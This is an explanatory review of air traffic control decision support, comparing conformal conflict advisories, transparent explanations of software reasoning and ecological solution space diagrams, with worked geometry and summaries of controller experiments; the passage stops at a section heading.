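# Transparency and ecological interface design as alternatives to conformal air traffic advisories

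## Conflict advisories, controller style and the case for transparency

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and they still do much of this by eye and from memory. They spot the flights that will come too close and decide what to tell the pilots, while computers supply the radar picture, some alarms and a few measuring tools. For decades engineers have tried to build software that also suggests manoeuvres, but controllers have often rejected its suggestions, including safe ones.

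Researchers have worked on two remedies. The first is conformance, in which the software solves a conflict the way the individual controller would have solved it. The second keeps the advice the same and changes the display to increase transparency, which is how well the display lets its user understand what the system is doing and why. Designers can do this by explaining the software's reasoning, or by drawing the limits that the traffic itself imposes, an approach called ecological interface design.

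### Keeping aircraft apart

En-route controllers manage flights between airports, mostly at cruising altitude. To map out the job, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, watched two controllers on duty at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre. The centre directs flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Its controllers work in pairs, each pair handling one sector (a block of airspace). The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions to fly a certain heading, altitude or speed. The coordinating controller deals with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic.

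The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, two aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The horizontal minimum varies with altitude and equipment. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, sets it at 5 miles below roughly 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that, with 3 miles in designated areas at lower levels where surveillance is good enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of both horizontal and vertical separation at the same time if nobody intervenes.

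Conflict detection and resolution means noticing in time that two aircraft will lose separation, and changing a heading, speed or altitude to prevent it. At Maastricht, controllers compare altitudes first, then directions, and consider relative speed only if both look doubtful, because speed takes more effort to process. If they suspect a conflict, they can select the two flights and have a tool extend both tracks to the closest point of approach (CPA), where the distance between the aircraft will be smallest if both continue as planned. Automatic alerts serve as a backup, and the last one comes about two minutes before a loss of separation.

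Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude, both at 480 knots, on tracks that cross at a right angle, and each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point. Without intervention, they arrive together after five minutes, with a CPA of zero. If the controller delays one of them so that it still has a distance *d* to go when the other passes the crossing point, their CPA is *d* divided by the square root of 2. To keep them 5 miles apart, *d* has to be at least 7.1 miles, or about 53 seconds of flying. A more cautious controller who wants 8 miles between them needs a delay of about 85 seconds.

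Controllers can open up that gap in several ways. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, illustrates four safe solutions to the same right-angle crossing, using turns alone. The controller can turn aircraft A behind B or turn B behind A. Under the international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right should give way, but controllers tend to choose without regard to that rule. They like turning one aircraft behind the other because they can then stop watching the pair, though others prefer to turn both slightly, which keeps the detours short and shares them between the aircraft. The fourth solution is to turn B in front of A, which adds miles and probably requires more monitoring. Controllers can also change altitude or speed, and they can choose when to act.

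The margin also varies, even for a single controller. De Rooij and colleagues describe how, in quiet periods, controllers wait to see whether a distant conflict disappears by itself and look for shortcuts that save the airline time. Under heavy workload, the same controllers act at once, take the first satisfactory solution they think of and often leave a larger buffer.

### Why controllers turn advice down

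A resolution advisory is a computer's suggestion to the controller of a specific manoeuvre that solves a conflict, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees right to reach a target closest point of approach (CPA) of 6 miles. The software typically searches for the solution that minimises a quantity such as extra distance or fuel. The controller is more likely to choose one that saves effort and attention. The two solutions can therefore turn different aircraft even when both are safe.

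Westin reviews a long record of such disagreements. Some early projects, such as ARC 2000, aimed at full automation, and their developers later reduced parts of them to decision aids when full automation proved out of reach. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), an aid for detecting conflicts, reached working controllers, who found that its warnings often came after they had already seen the problem. They used it mainly to replace paper flight strips and to amend routes. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, paid more attention to controllers' habits in its Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA). Its designers collected strategies from controllers and had the software offer a ranked list with enough solutions to suit most of them. In small trials, controllers generally liked it, but they kept checking whether the suggested solution would work and spent a good deal of time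 searching the list for the one they preferred. Preferences also differed by place, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring changes of altitude.

A mismatch in style is only one possible reason controllers reject advisories. Some tools have also relied on uncertain predictions and raised alarms too often or too late, and it is sensible for a controller to ignore an unreliable tool. Controllers may also want to keep the work they enjoy. *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011) reports interviews with 20 controllers at one central European provider. They most often named radar work, including conflict detection and resolution, as motivating, and they disliked boredom. All 20 denied that automation could do their core tasks better than a human, though the researchers concede that the question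 was a leading one. Bekier's related doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, found that trust and job satisfaction explained only 4 to 7% of controllers' willingness to accept automation. Controllers were no longer willing to accept it once it took the decision away from them. If part of the resistance comes from people who want to keep the interesting part of their job, neither a more familiar solution nor a better explanation will remove all of it.

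### Advice in the controller's own style

CORA's designers had fitted their tool to controllers as a group. Westin and his co-workers asked what would happen if a tool were fitted to the individual controller. They define strategic conformance as how closely a system's apparent way of solving a problem matches that of the individual controller. They include the word "apparent" because the controller sees an instruction, such as to turn aircraft A behind aircraft B, and infers the reasoning from it. A system could reach the same instruction through quite different reasoning without the controller knowing.

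The evidence for the idea comes mainly from MUFASA, a European research project, whose central experiment Westin reports in full. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved a series of short simulated conflicts by hand. Two weeks later they met the same traffic again, rotated and renamed so that they would not recognise it, and received advice from what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution and half replayed a colleague's contrasting but safe one, with no algorithm involved. Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also rated their own more highly and responded to them about a second faster. Yet they rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page on the follow-up project, gives the count as 61.) Westin calls the sixteen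 experienced, but they averaged two and a half years in the job, and three were still finishing their training.

Two details of the set-up limit what one can conclude from the gap between 75.0% and 56.6%. The traffic stayed at one altitude, so controllers could not use the vertical solutions that many of them prefer in real life. Every advisory, regardless of whose solution it was, also appeared in a solution space diagram, which shows the safe and unsafe headings around the selected aircraft. Controllers could see why a colleague's solution was safe, so the 56.6% does not measure how they treat unfamiliar suggestions presented without that information.

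Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* examined, with fourteen Swedish controllers, three explanations for why controllers might reject their own solutions. The first was prejudice against machines. Experienced controllers said in questionnaires that they preferred a human adviser, but the supposed source of the advice made little difference to what they did in the simulator. The second was that people are inconsistent, which the thesis analyses more fully. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass an aircraft in front of or behind the other, but varied in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A "personal style" may therefore be too loose to determine a complete advisory, and an exact replay of a controller's solution from a month earlier can look wrong to that controller.

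The remaining explanation was that controllers had not understood what the advice was for. The reason for a 20-degree turn is not clear from seeing it on the screen, even to the controller who once chose it.

### What copying cannot do

A more basic limit of conformance is that advice that only copies the controller cannot improve on the controller, even if every controller were perfectly consistent. Kirwan and Flynn had argued years earlier, in work for EUROCONTROL, that a tool built on human strategies offers no advantage over them and repeats their mistakes. Westin replies that a conformal system could still save time and reduce workload, that its designers could remove poor habits, and that it might find solutions the controller had missed but would recognise as fitting their own style. He also suggests using conformance mainly at the start, to get a new tool accepted, and then gradually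 shifting its advice towards more efficient solutions.

The last step in that reply still needs controllers to accept advice that departs from their own habits, so it only postpones the original problem. Westin grants that non-conformal advisories, which are safe but differ from what the controller would have done, may contribute more to safety and performance where the controller's preferred solution is poor. Future software should be able to look further ahead and consider more airspace than one person can, and much of its value would come from solutions that a controller working on one sector would not have thought of. If controllers accept advice because it resembles their own solutions, they may also keep accepting it when it is bad.

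The case for transparency starts with advisories that are safe but unfamiliar to the controller, which conformance cannot help with. The question is whether controllers can accept such advisories if the system shows its reasoning. MAHALO, a later European project, asked whether developers should build automation that is conformal, transparent, or both. In a paper linked to that project, *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020) proposed combining the two. A system with information about a controller's preferences could explain why its solution differed from them and why it was better.

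The obvious difficulty with transparency is that controllers have little time to take in an explanation. In the MUFASA experiment, they had fifteen seconds to respond to an advisory and usually took five or six. De Rooij and colleagues therefore ask for displays that let controllers quickly understand why the system recommends one clearance over other safe ones, and they warn that elaborate pictures add mental work. They see simple software that imitates controllers as a way to avoid needing much explanation. There are several competing theories of how showing the system's reasoning could increase or reduce acceptance.

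Testing any of them requires some care with words, because researchers measure at least four different things:

- Acceptance is what the controller does with an advisory: take it, alter it or reject it.
- Agreement is the controller's rating of the advisory, which in these experiments ran from 1 to 100.
- Understanding is whether the controller can tell what the system is suggesting and why.
- Trust is the controller's willingness to rely on the system, which can exist before the first advisory and changes with experience.

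Acceptance and agreement usually go together, though Westin saw controllers reject advice they agreed with and accept advice they did not. Acceptance is the easiest measure to count, but probably also the easiest to misread. In the MUFASA experiment, it rose from 57.0% in light traffic to 74.6% in heavy traffic. That difference was almost as large as the one between advice based on a colleague's solution and advice based on the controller's own. Agreement also rose, although the advice was no better in heavy traffic. The researchers suspected that controllers short of time had not examined it fully.

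## How showing the reasoning could win acceptance, or lose it

In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) distinguish two reasons controllers reject safe advice: they cannot tell what the software is doing or why, or they would solve the conflict another way. Transparency directly addresses a lack of understanding. It is much less clear whether it can overcome a difference in strategy, because an explanation might persuade the controller or just make the disagreement more obvious.

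In the right-angle crossing described earlier, aircraft A is flying west and aircraft B north. The controller would turn A left, to pass behind B. The software instead advises turning B 15 degrees right, to pass behind A, which gives a CPA of 7.4 miles. A 10-degree turn would give 4.9 miles, just short of the minimum. Suppose the software picked B because B will leave the sector at a point to the right of its present track, so the turn adds no distance to its route, while turning A would add about 3 miles. On an opaque display, the controller sees only the advised heading.

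### From display to decision

Westin argues that transparency improves the controller's understanding of the system, which shapes the controller's attitude towards it, and that this attitude decides whether the controller accepts or rejects the advice. Conformance also improves understanding, because controllers can easily think of a reason for advice that matches their own plan. For example, a controller who was already planning to turn aircraft A left knows that A will then pass behind aircraft B and the pair will need no more watching, but has no such reason in mind if the system advises turning B instead.

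If conformance works by making advice easier to understand, it should matter less when the display explains the advice. An explanation can add little to a conformal advisory, which the controller already understands, but a lot to a non-conformal one. Westin therefore predicted that conformal advice would bring higher acceptance, higher agreement and faster responses only when the display was less transparent. Under this substitution hypothesis, transparency can take the place of conformance. The MAHALO team reasoned similarly. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), Westin, Borst and colleagues expected transparency to help most where the controller's solution and the software's differ, and thought that conformance might reduce the need for it where they match.

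Some evidence from other fields fits this reasoning. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people used an invented dating site that promised five top matches. Those who got five trusted the site without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more after a simple explanation, and those who got only two needed a detailed one. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), a participant adjusting a design with an AI's help said that an explanation made an unexpected suggestion easier to accept.

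However, better understanding may not improve the controller's attitude. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since people who learn that a system is unreliable should trust it less. A better attitude may not change decisions either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but did not accept the AI's advice more often.

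A controller may understand why the software chose to turn B, trust the software in general and still prefer to turn A. Transparency can therefore replace conformance only to the extent that controllers reject unfamiliar advice because they do not understand it, rather than because they prefer another solution.

### What there is to explain

"Showing the reasoning" can mean several things, and Westin draws on three models to separate them.

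Brown, who wrote about computer tutors, distinguished three kinds of transparency. Domain transparency helps users understand the situation, internal transparency helps them understand how the system reasons, and embedding transparency helps them see how they and the system connect to the real world. Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted an established account of situation awareness for people who supervise robots and other autonomous agents. In that account, a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues' three levels cover what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it predicts will follow. The third model comes from recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic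 Commerce*, tested explanations of how the software reached a recommendation, why it made that recommendation and what trade-offs were involved.

Applied to the advice to turn B 15 degrees right, the models would lead to these explanations:

| Model | Kind of transparency | What the controller would see |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Domain | The headings that keep B at least 5 miles from A, and those that do not |
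| | Internal | The software's rule: of all the safe turns, choose the one that adds least distance |
| | Embedding | The advised track on the radar picture, where B will actually fly it |
| Chen and colleagues | Level 1: what | Turn B 15 degrees right to resolve the conflict with A |
| | Level 2: why | The 5-mile minimum, both aircraft's exit points and the distance each turn would add |
| | Level 3: what follows | A CPA of 7.4 miles in a little over four minutes, with the uncertainty in that forecast |
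| Wang and Benbasat | How | The software compared turns for both aircraft and ranked them by added distance |
| | Why | The turn takes B towards its exit point |
| | Trade-off | Turning A would also be safe but would add 3 miles |

A display can do well on one kind of transparency and badly on another. With full domain transparency, the controller could see that a 15-degree turn for B and a left turn for A are equally safe, but would still not know why the software advised turning B. Ecological displays mainly provide domain transparency, because the limits they show are the same whatever the software advises.

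Chen and colleagues think a display does not always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough for a decision. A controller would then see that B will pass 7.4 miles from A, but not the distance saved.

Wang and Benbasat found that different explanations strengthened different beliefs about the software. Explanations of how it worked made shoppers think it was more competent and more benevolent, meaning that it acted in their interest. Explanations of why it recommended a product also strengthened belief in its benevolence, and explanations of trade-offs strengthened belief in its integrity. Shoppers have reason to wonder whose interests a recommendation serves, and controllers might well wonder too if an advisory saves an airline fuel but gives them more to monitor.

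The trade-off explanation deals more directly with the controller's own plan than any other entry in the table. It compares turning B with turning A and gives the reason for the choice. It is therefore the most likely to change a controller's mind, but also the most likely to provoke disagreement.

### Why an explanation might backfire

On the opaque display, a controller who is surprised by the advice to turn B may trust it, supposing that the software has found a problem further along A's route. The trade-off explanation shows that turning A was also safe and that the software chose B to save 3 miles. A controller who is about to hand B to the next sector and would rather leave it alone may find the extra 3 miles acceptable, and so now have a specific reason to object. According to this exposure argument, transparency lowers acceptance of non-conformal advice because it shows controllers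 exactly where the software departs from their preferences.

Westin and colleagues recognised that controllers in MUFASA might have rejected some advisories because the display helped them find alternatives they considered better. A diagram of the safe headings shows the advised turn alongside the alternatives.

Controllers have also picked out this kind of disagreement in practice. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two software agents run a simulated sector, on a display that marked which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, although the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The controllers only commented on the agents' behaviour, so the sessions do not show whether noticing such a disagreement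 makes controllers reject more advice. It could also help them make allowances for a system they know to be overcautious.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, provide some evidence that explanations can do harm. They built a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was, and one version coloured each word by its effect on the rating. The colours helped people who had no clear idea of how the program worked, but people who already had a clear idea fixated on the flaws and lost confidence. Controllers have firm ideas about how to solve conflicts, but they may not have firm ideas about how the software works.

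The harm in that study fell on people who had thought the program was working well, which suggests a complication for the exposure argument. An explanation could reduce acceptance of conformal advice too. If the software advises turning A left, a controller may assume the advice is based on the usual reasons, then learn from the explanation that the software was only minimising distance and happened to reach the same answer.

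Other evidence counts against showing the reasoning. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm that scored three of them far too low. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the bad scores than people who did not, although the researchers had expected explanations to make those scores stand out. Explanations can evidently persuade people even when they should prompt disagreement.

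Whether showing the reasoning wins acceptance may depend partly on timing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. They often paid little attention to the content of an explanation, especially when the AI agreed with them. The longer they had spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to change it. A controller might therefore be more likely to accept an advisory that arrives before they have settled on turning A than the same advisory 30 seconds later.

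### Clutter and reading time

Any explanation also takes up screen space and some of the controller's attention. Westin notes that showing too much can slow visual search, cause missed changes and confusion, and even increase confidence in wrong judgements. He found no guidelines specifying how much to show.

The trade-off explanation could read: "Turn B rather than A: B's exit point lies to the right, so B loses no distance, while turning A would add 3 miles." At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, those 24 words would take about six seconds to read, as long as controllers in the MUFASA experiment usually took for their entire response. Westin considers written explanations impractical under such time pressure and suggests building the reasons into the drawing of the advisory.

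Better layout reduces the time that explanations add but does not eliminate it. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. Explanations improved people's understanding but made them slower to choose. A structured layout added less than half as much time as unstructured text. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reserves its most detailed displays for training and later review, on the view that so much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily in routine work.

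These drawbacks apply whether or not the advice matches the controller's plan. They could lower acceptance of both kinds of advice, or leave it unchanged because controllers have no time to read the explanation. Either result would be weak evidence about whether understanding can replace conformance.

### Telling substitution from exposure

To separate the two theories, an experiment has to vary conformance and transparency together in a factorial design. The simplest version has four cells: conformal and non-conformal advice, each on an opaque and a transparent display. The acceptance rates below are invented. The opaque column is the same under both theories, but the transparent column differs.

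| | Opaque | Transparent, under substitution | Transparent, under exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal advice | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Non-conformal advice | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Conformance gap | 20 points | 5 points | 35 points |
| Average acceptance | 70% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Under substitution, the explanation persuades some controllers who would have rejected the advice to turn B, while clutter slightly reduces acceptance of the advice to turn A. The gap in acceptance shrinks from 20 points to 5. Under exposure, the explanation reassures controllers that the software's approach matches theirs when it does and strengthens their objections when it does not, so the gap grows from 20 points to 35.

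The experiment has to estimate the difference between the gaps, which statisticians call the interaction:

interaction = (gap on the transparent display) − (gap on the opaque display)

It is 5 − 20 = −15 points under substitution and 35 − 20 = +15 points under exposure. The main effect of transparency, the change in average acceptance, is +2.5 points in both cases. Researchers who looked only at the main effect would conclude that transparency helps slightly and could not tell which theory was right. The MUFASA experiment cannot show which is right either, because it used a single display throughout.

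A negative interaction can appear even when transparency doesn't increase acceptance of non-conformal advice. If transparency reduced acceptance of conformal advice from 80% to 65% and left acceptance of non-conformal advice at 60%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 5. Researchers therefore need to check that acceptance of non-conformal advice has risen.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because random error in all four cells adds up. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 280 independent decisions per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point interaction under substitution, compared with about 80 per cell for the original 20-point gap. Having the same controllers work in all four cells can reduce these numbers, but the first test of the hypothesis, with nine trainees, had only 36 decisions in total and found no significant interaction.

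In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) found a pattern resembling both theories in a single experiment. In an online course, 103 students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh and lenient graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the correction worked, and some saw the original grades as well. Among students who saw only the final grade, those who had done worse than they expected rated their trust in the system 1.16 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 6, than those who had not. This gap disappeared when students also read the explanation, but returned, at 1.12 points, when they saw the original grades as well. Transparency had no significant main effect on trust.

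The result suggests that substitution and exposure may both be right, each for different kinds of explanation. Kizilcec thinks the original grades may have confused the students, or drawn their attention from the fairness of the method back to the result they disliked. However, the groups were small, and a disappointing grade is more personal than an unexpected heading.

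## The solution space diagram: drawing the safe options

The solution space diagram marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a loss of separation for the selected aircraft. The controller is free to choose any of the others, whether or not the software has suggested one. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment saw the diagram with every advisory, but it does not show the software's reasoning. Its designers were following ecological interface design, so they drew the limits on safe choices instead of recommending one.

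### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out ecological interface design around 1990, using a simulated industrial process as their example. "Ecology" here means the environment people work in, including the physical laws and safety rules that limit what they can do. The designer shows those limits on the screen, so users can see which actions are open to them instead of working it out. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, describe this as turning a cognitive task into a perceptual one. They prefer limits to ready-made solutions because the laws of physics still apply when a situation breaks the assumptions behind an optimised solution, which can then fail, or when no procedure exists because nobody anticipated the event.

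Designers begin with a work domain analysis, which describes what the system is for and what constrains it. They usually write it as an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical details. Klomp (2023), in the Delft doctoral thesis *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*, created one for a future form of en-route control in which every aircraft follows a planned route with agreed times.

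| Level | Question it answers | Examples in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What is the system for? | Safety, productivity, efficiency |
| Abstract function | Which laws and priorities govern it? | Movement, separation, economy |
| Generalised function | How can it satisfy them? | Flight plans, aircraft performance, the space open to movement |
| Physical function | What are its components, and what can they do? | Waypoints, speed ranges, sector boundaries, other traffic |
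| Physical form | Where are they, and what are their dimensions? | Positions, speeds, sizes and shapes |

Going down the hierarchy shows how the system achieves something, and going up shows why a detail matters. For example, aircraft B's position and speed matter because B takes up part of the space in which aircraft A could move. A has to stay out of that part to keep its separation from B, which keeps both flights safe. An ordinary radar screen shows mainly the lower levels, such as positions, altitudes and speeds, and controllers work out the middle levels in their heads. The solution space diagram draws those middle levels for them. The analysis identifies what designers should make visible but not how to draw it, which Klomp describes as a creative step.

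Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people act at work. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic. In rule-based behaviour, people recognise a familiar situation and apply a solution that has worked before. In knowledge-based behaviour, they reason from how the system works because no familiar solution fits.

Klomp used this distinction to describe how controllers might use a display of limits. In an urgent conflict, they can look at each aircraft in turn and move whichever has more free space. With more time, they can check a standard practice, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one, against the display. In an unfamiliar situation, they can use it to test a plan that involves several aircraft. The display supports all three approaches without requiring any one of them.

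### Why limits suit controllers with different styles

The limits on a display are the same for every controller, so the display, unlike conformal software, does not depend on knowing each controller's habits. A controller who would turn A behind B and a colleague who would turn A in front can both find their solution among the safe options. Westin therefore suggests ecological displays as a complement to personalised advice.

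One early display of this type, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS), came out of PHARE, a European research programme in the 1990s. PHARE set out to build highly automated tools for resolving conflicts but, according to Klomp, its developers gave up the idea early on because controllers did not accept it. They built HIPS instead, in which controllers changed an aircraft's route themselves and saw coloured zones where the new route would bring it too close to other traffic.

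HIPS also had problems with acceptance. Its zones did not always match controllers' own view of how serious a conflict was, and they sometimes contradicted the separate conflict-detection software, which made controllers distrust the tool. Drawing limits avoids disagreement over which solution to choose, but controllers can still dispute where the software draws them.

### Building the diagram

The geometry behind the diagram predates its use in air traffic control. Engineers proposed it to prevent collisions between ships, and roboticists call the resulting shape a velocity obstacle. Capiot (2017), in *Ecological Altitude Display Design for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, notes that the original solution space diagram was for aircraft that kept themselves apart without a controller.

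This example uses the right-angle crossing again, but with slower aircraft that are closer together. A is flying west and B north, both at 260 knots and the same altitude. They are 20 nautical miles apart, with B south-west of A, and will collide in a little over three minutes if neither manoeuvres. The controller selects A, and the software builds the diagram in five steps.

First, it places a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B. This is B's protected zone, and separation is lost if A enters it.

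Second, it subtracts B's velocity from A's to find how A moves relative to B. Seen from B, A is approaching from the north-east at 368 knots, straight towards the centre of the circle.

Third, it draws two lines from A that just touch the circle on either side. These tangent lines enclose a cone. If A's relative velocity points into the cone, A will pass through the protected zone, and if it points outside, A will miss it. The radius of the circle meets each tangent at a right angle, so the angle between the middle of the cone and either side is:

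half-angle = arcsin(separation minimum / current distance)

Here it is arcsin(5/20), or about 14.5 degrees.

A controller can tell a pilot to fly a heading or a speed but not a relative velocity, so the fourth step is to add B's velocity back to every point in the cone. This moves the cone's tip from the centre of the diagram, where A is, to the end of an arrow that represents B's velocity. The cone keeps its shape and direction, but it now covers A's own unsafe headings and speeds.

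Finally, the software removes the speeds that A cannot fly. If A can fly between 200 and 320 knots, the software draws a circle for each of those speeds and keeps only the ring between them. The part of the cone inside the ring is the no-go zone. With more traffic, the software repeats these steps for each aircraft, and A is safe if the tip of its velocity arrow lies outside all the no-go zones.

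### What the example shows

A's velocity arrow points west and ends in the middle of the no-go zone. At 260 knots, A has to turn about 29 degrees left or right to get out of it. This is twice the cone's half-angle, because B flies at the same speed as A, which puts the tip of the cone on the circle that the end of A's arrow traces as A turns.

A can turn left to a heading of about 241 degrees and pass behind B, or turn right to about 299 degrees and pass ahead. Both turns give a CPA of 5 miles. The diagram shows both as safe, so it supports controllers whether they prefer to send one aircraft behind the other or in front of it.

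The controller cannot solve this conflict with speed alone. On its present heading, A would have to fly slower than about 153 knots or faster than about 441, and both lie well outside the ring. The diagram makes this visible at a glance, because the no-go zone covers the whole width of the ring to the west. A change of speed can still reduce the turn that A needs:

| A's speed | Left turn, to pass behind B | Right turn, to pass ahead of B |
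|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 18 degrees | Not possible with 5 miles of separation |
| 260 knots | 29 degrees | 29 degrees |
| 320 knots | 35 degrees | 14 degrees |

Controllers usually send the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one, and Borst and colleagues point out that the diagram shows why. The slower aircraft has more free space on the side that takes it behind the other, and it needs only a small turn to get there.

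When the two aircraft fly at equal speeds, the diagram treats the two turns as equivalent, although a controller might not. A reaches its closest point to B about 2.6 minutes after the left turn and about 4.4 minutes after the right turn, so the controller would have to watch the pair for longer if A turned right to pass ahead of B.

### Reading the other aircraft from its triangle

A controller can also work backwards from a triangle to the aircraft that caused it. The tip gives the other aircraft's velocity. In the example, the tip is due north of the centre at a distance that represents 260 knots, so B is flying north at 260 knots. The triangle opens in the direction from A to B, which here is south-west.

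The triangle widens as the two aircraft get closer. Its half-angle is about 7 degrees at 40 miles, 14.5 degrees at 20 miles and 30 degrees at 10 miles. The width also shows how waiting increases the turn required. A would have needed a turn of only about 14 degrees if the controller had acted at 40 miles, but would need 60 degrees at 10 miles.

The length of a line from the end of A's arrow to the tip of the triangle represents the speed of one aircraft relative to the other. The longer the line, the less time is left for a given distance. Here the relative speed is 368 knots, so 20 miles takes 3.3 minutes.

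Researchers have also used a reduced version called the heading band, which keeps only a narrow band of the diagram and marks a conflict as a range of blocked headings. In the example, headings from 241 to 299 degrees would be blocked at A's present speed. The controller can still pick a safe heading, but no longer sees the full shape that shows where B is and how it is moving.

Westin classed the heading band as less transparent than the full triangle for that reason, and compared the two in an experiment with advisories. Trainees changed speed, or speed and heading together, more often when solving conflicts with the triangle than with the heading band. This complicates the claim that a display of limits leaves controllers free to follow their own style, because the display can change which solutions they think of, even though it lets them choose any safe one.

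### What people did with the diagram alone

Tests without advisories show whether the diagram itself helps people control traffic, apart from any effect on whether they accept advice. In *Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task*, Mercado Velasco, Borst and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people with different levels of expertise to merge aircraft into a single route. With the diagram, participants found solutions faster, gave significantly fewer commands and rated their workload lower. They also changed how they worked, giving fewer headings and sending aircraft to join the route earlier. Separation did not suffer. The professional controllers changed in the same ways but used the diagram more conservatively. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and want a larger, more realistic one.

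It is less certain whether people learn anything lasting from the diagram. Borst and colleagues gave 16 engineering students about three hours of training in resolving conflicts, spread over two days. All received the same instruction in good practice, but only half trained with the diagram. Everyone then took a test on an ordinary radar display. After excluding one outlier from each group, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the two groups of seven.

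The diagram may have helped with one difficult case, a right-angle crossing in which a third aircraft made the usual solution unsafe. Three of the seven students who trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who trained with it. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

While the students had the diagram, they steered aircraft just outside the no-go zones and used it to judge exactly when to turn them back towards their exit points. On the ordinary radar display, they still tried to steer close to the zones, but they had not learned to find the limits by eye, so they often turned the aircraft back too early and had to correct the mistake.

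### Expert caution

Flying close to a limit can look safe on the diagram but be risky in practice. Suppose A turns left by exactly 29 degrees and B is flying at 250 knots instead of 260. The CPA falls from 5 miles to 4.8, and the controller has lost separation. A controller who wanted 8 miles between the aircraft would have to turn A by about 47 degrees, so much of the free space on the diagram would be unacceptable to that controller.

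Researchers saw the same tendency with the travel space representation, a related display that shows where a controller can add a waypoint to an aircraft's route without causing a conflict. In *Ecological interface design*, Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2014) report that controllers in an early trial sometimes chose routes near the edge of the safe area or through narrow gaps between no-go areas. The researchers worried that such a display could leave traffic less able to absorb delays and other surprises.

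They therefore developed a measure of robustness. At each point along a route, the software tries many deviations in heading and speed, follows each for a short time and counts how many remain safe:

robustness = safe deviations / all deviations tried

In the experiment in Klomp's thesis, the software tried 561 deviations at every second of each route, with changes of up to 80 degrees and 20 knots, and followed each for two minutes. Klomp chose larger errors than one would expect in normal flight because they magnify the differences between people. The scores are therefore useful for comparison but do not give the real chance of an accident.

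Twelve people used the travel space display to manage traffic at a single altitude in six scenarios, some of which included an area that aircraft had to avoid. Four were doctoral students, four were professionals from air traffic research and development, and four were operational controllers, two of them still in on-the-job training. Across 1,116 flights, there were two losses of separation, and one aircraft entered an area it should have avoided. None of these three events involved the operational controllers. Since the participants always had the display, the experiment cannot show whether it made control safer than an ordinary radar screen would have.

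It does show that experience changed how people used the same picture. On average, the controllers' traffic was significantly more robust than either other group's. They gave more instructions, each making a smaller change, and tended to send aircraft on longer detours, although the difference in track miles was not statistically significant. The students often used the free space to find a solution, while the controllers typically used it to check one they already had in mind.

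The controllers also trusted the display less. One doubted it because it allowed so many close calls, and another felt uncomfortable working with it. Klomp attributes this to the display showing tight solutions as safe when the controllers had learned to avoid them. Their distrust was reasonable, since the software applied the legal minimum and they wanted a margin for error.

In a second experiment, Klomp added larger separation buffers to the display and marked areas that would lead to inefficient routes. Novices then controlled traffic about as robustly as the experts had in the first experiment. This suggests that a display can convey some of what experienced controllers know, though the comparison is between two separate experiments. In a third experiment, which also included a display for changing speeds, participants were free to choose their own strategies. These varied widely, and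 some were much more efficient than others.

### Altitude, prediction and clutter

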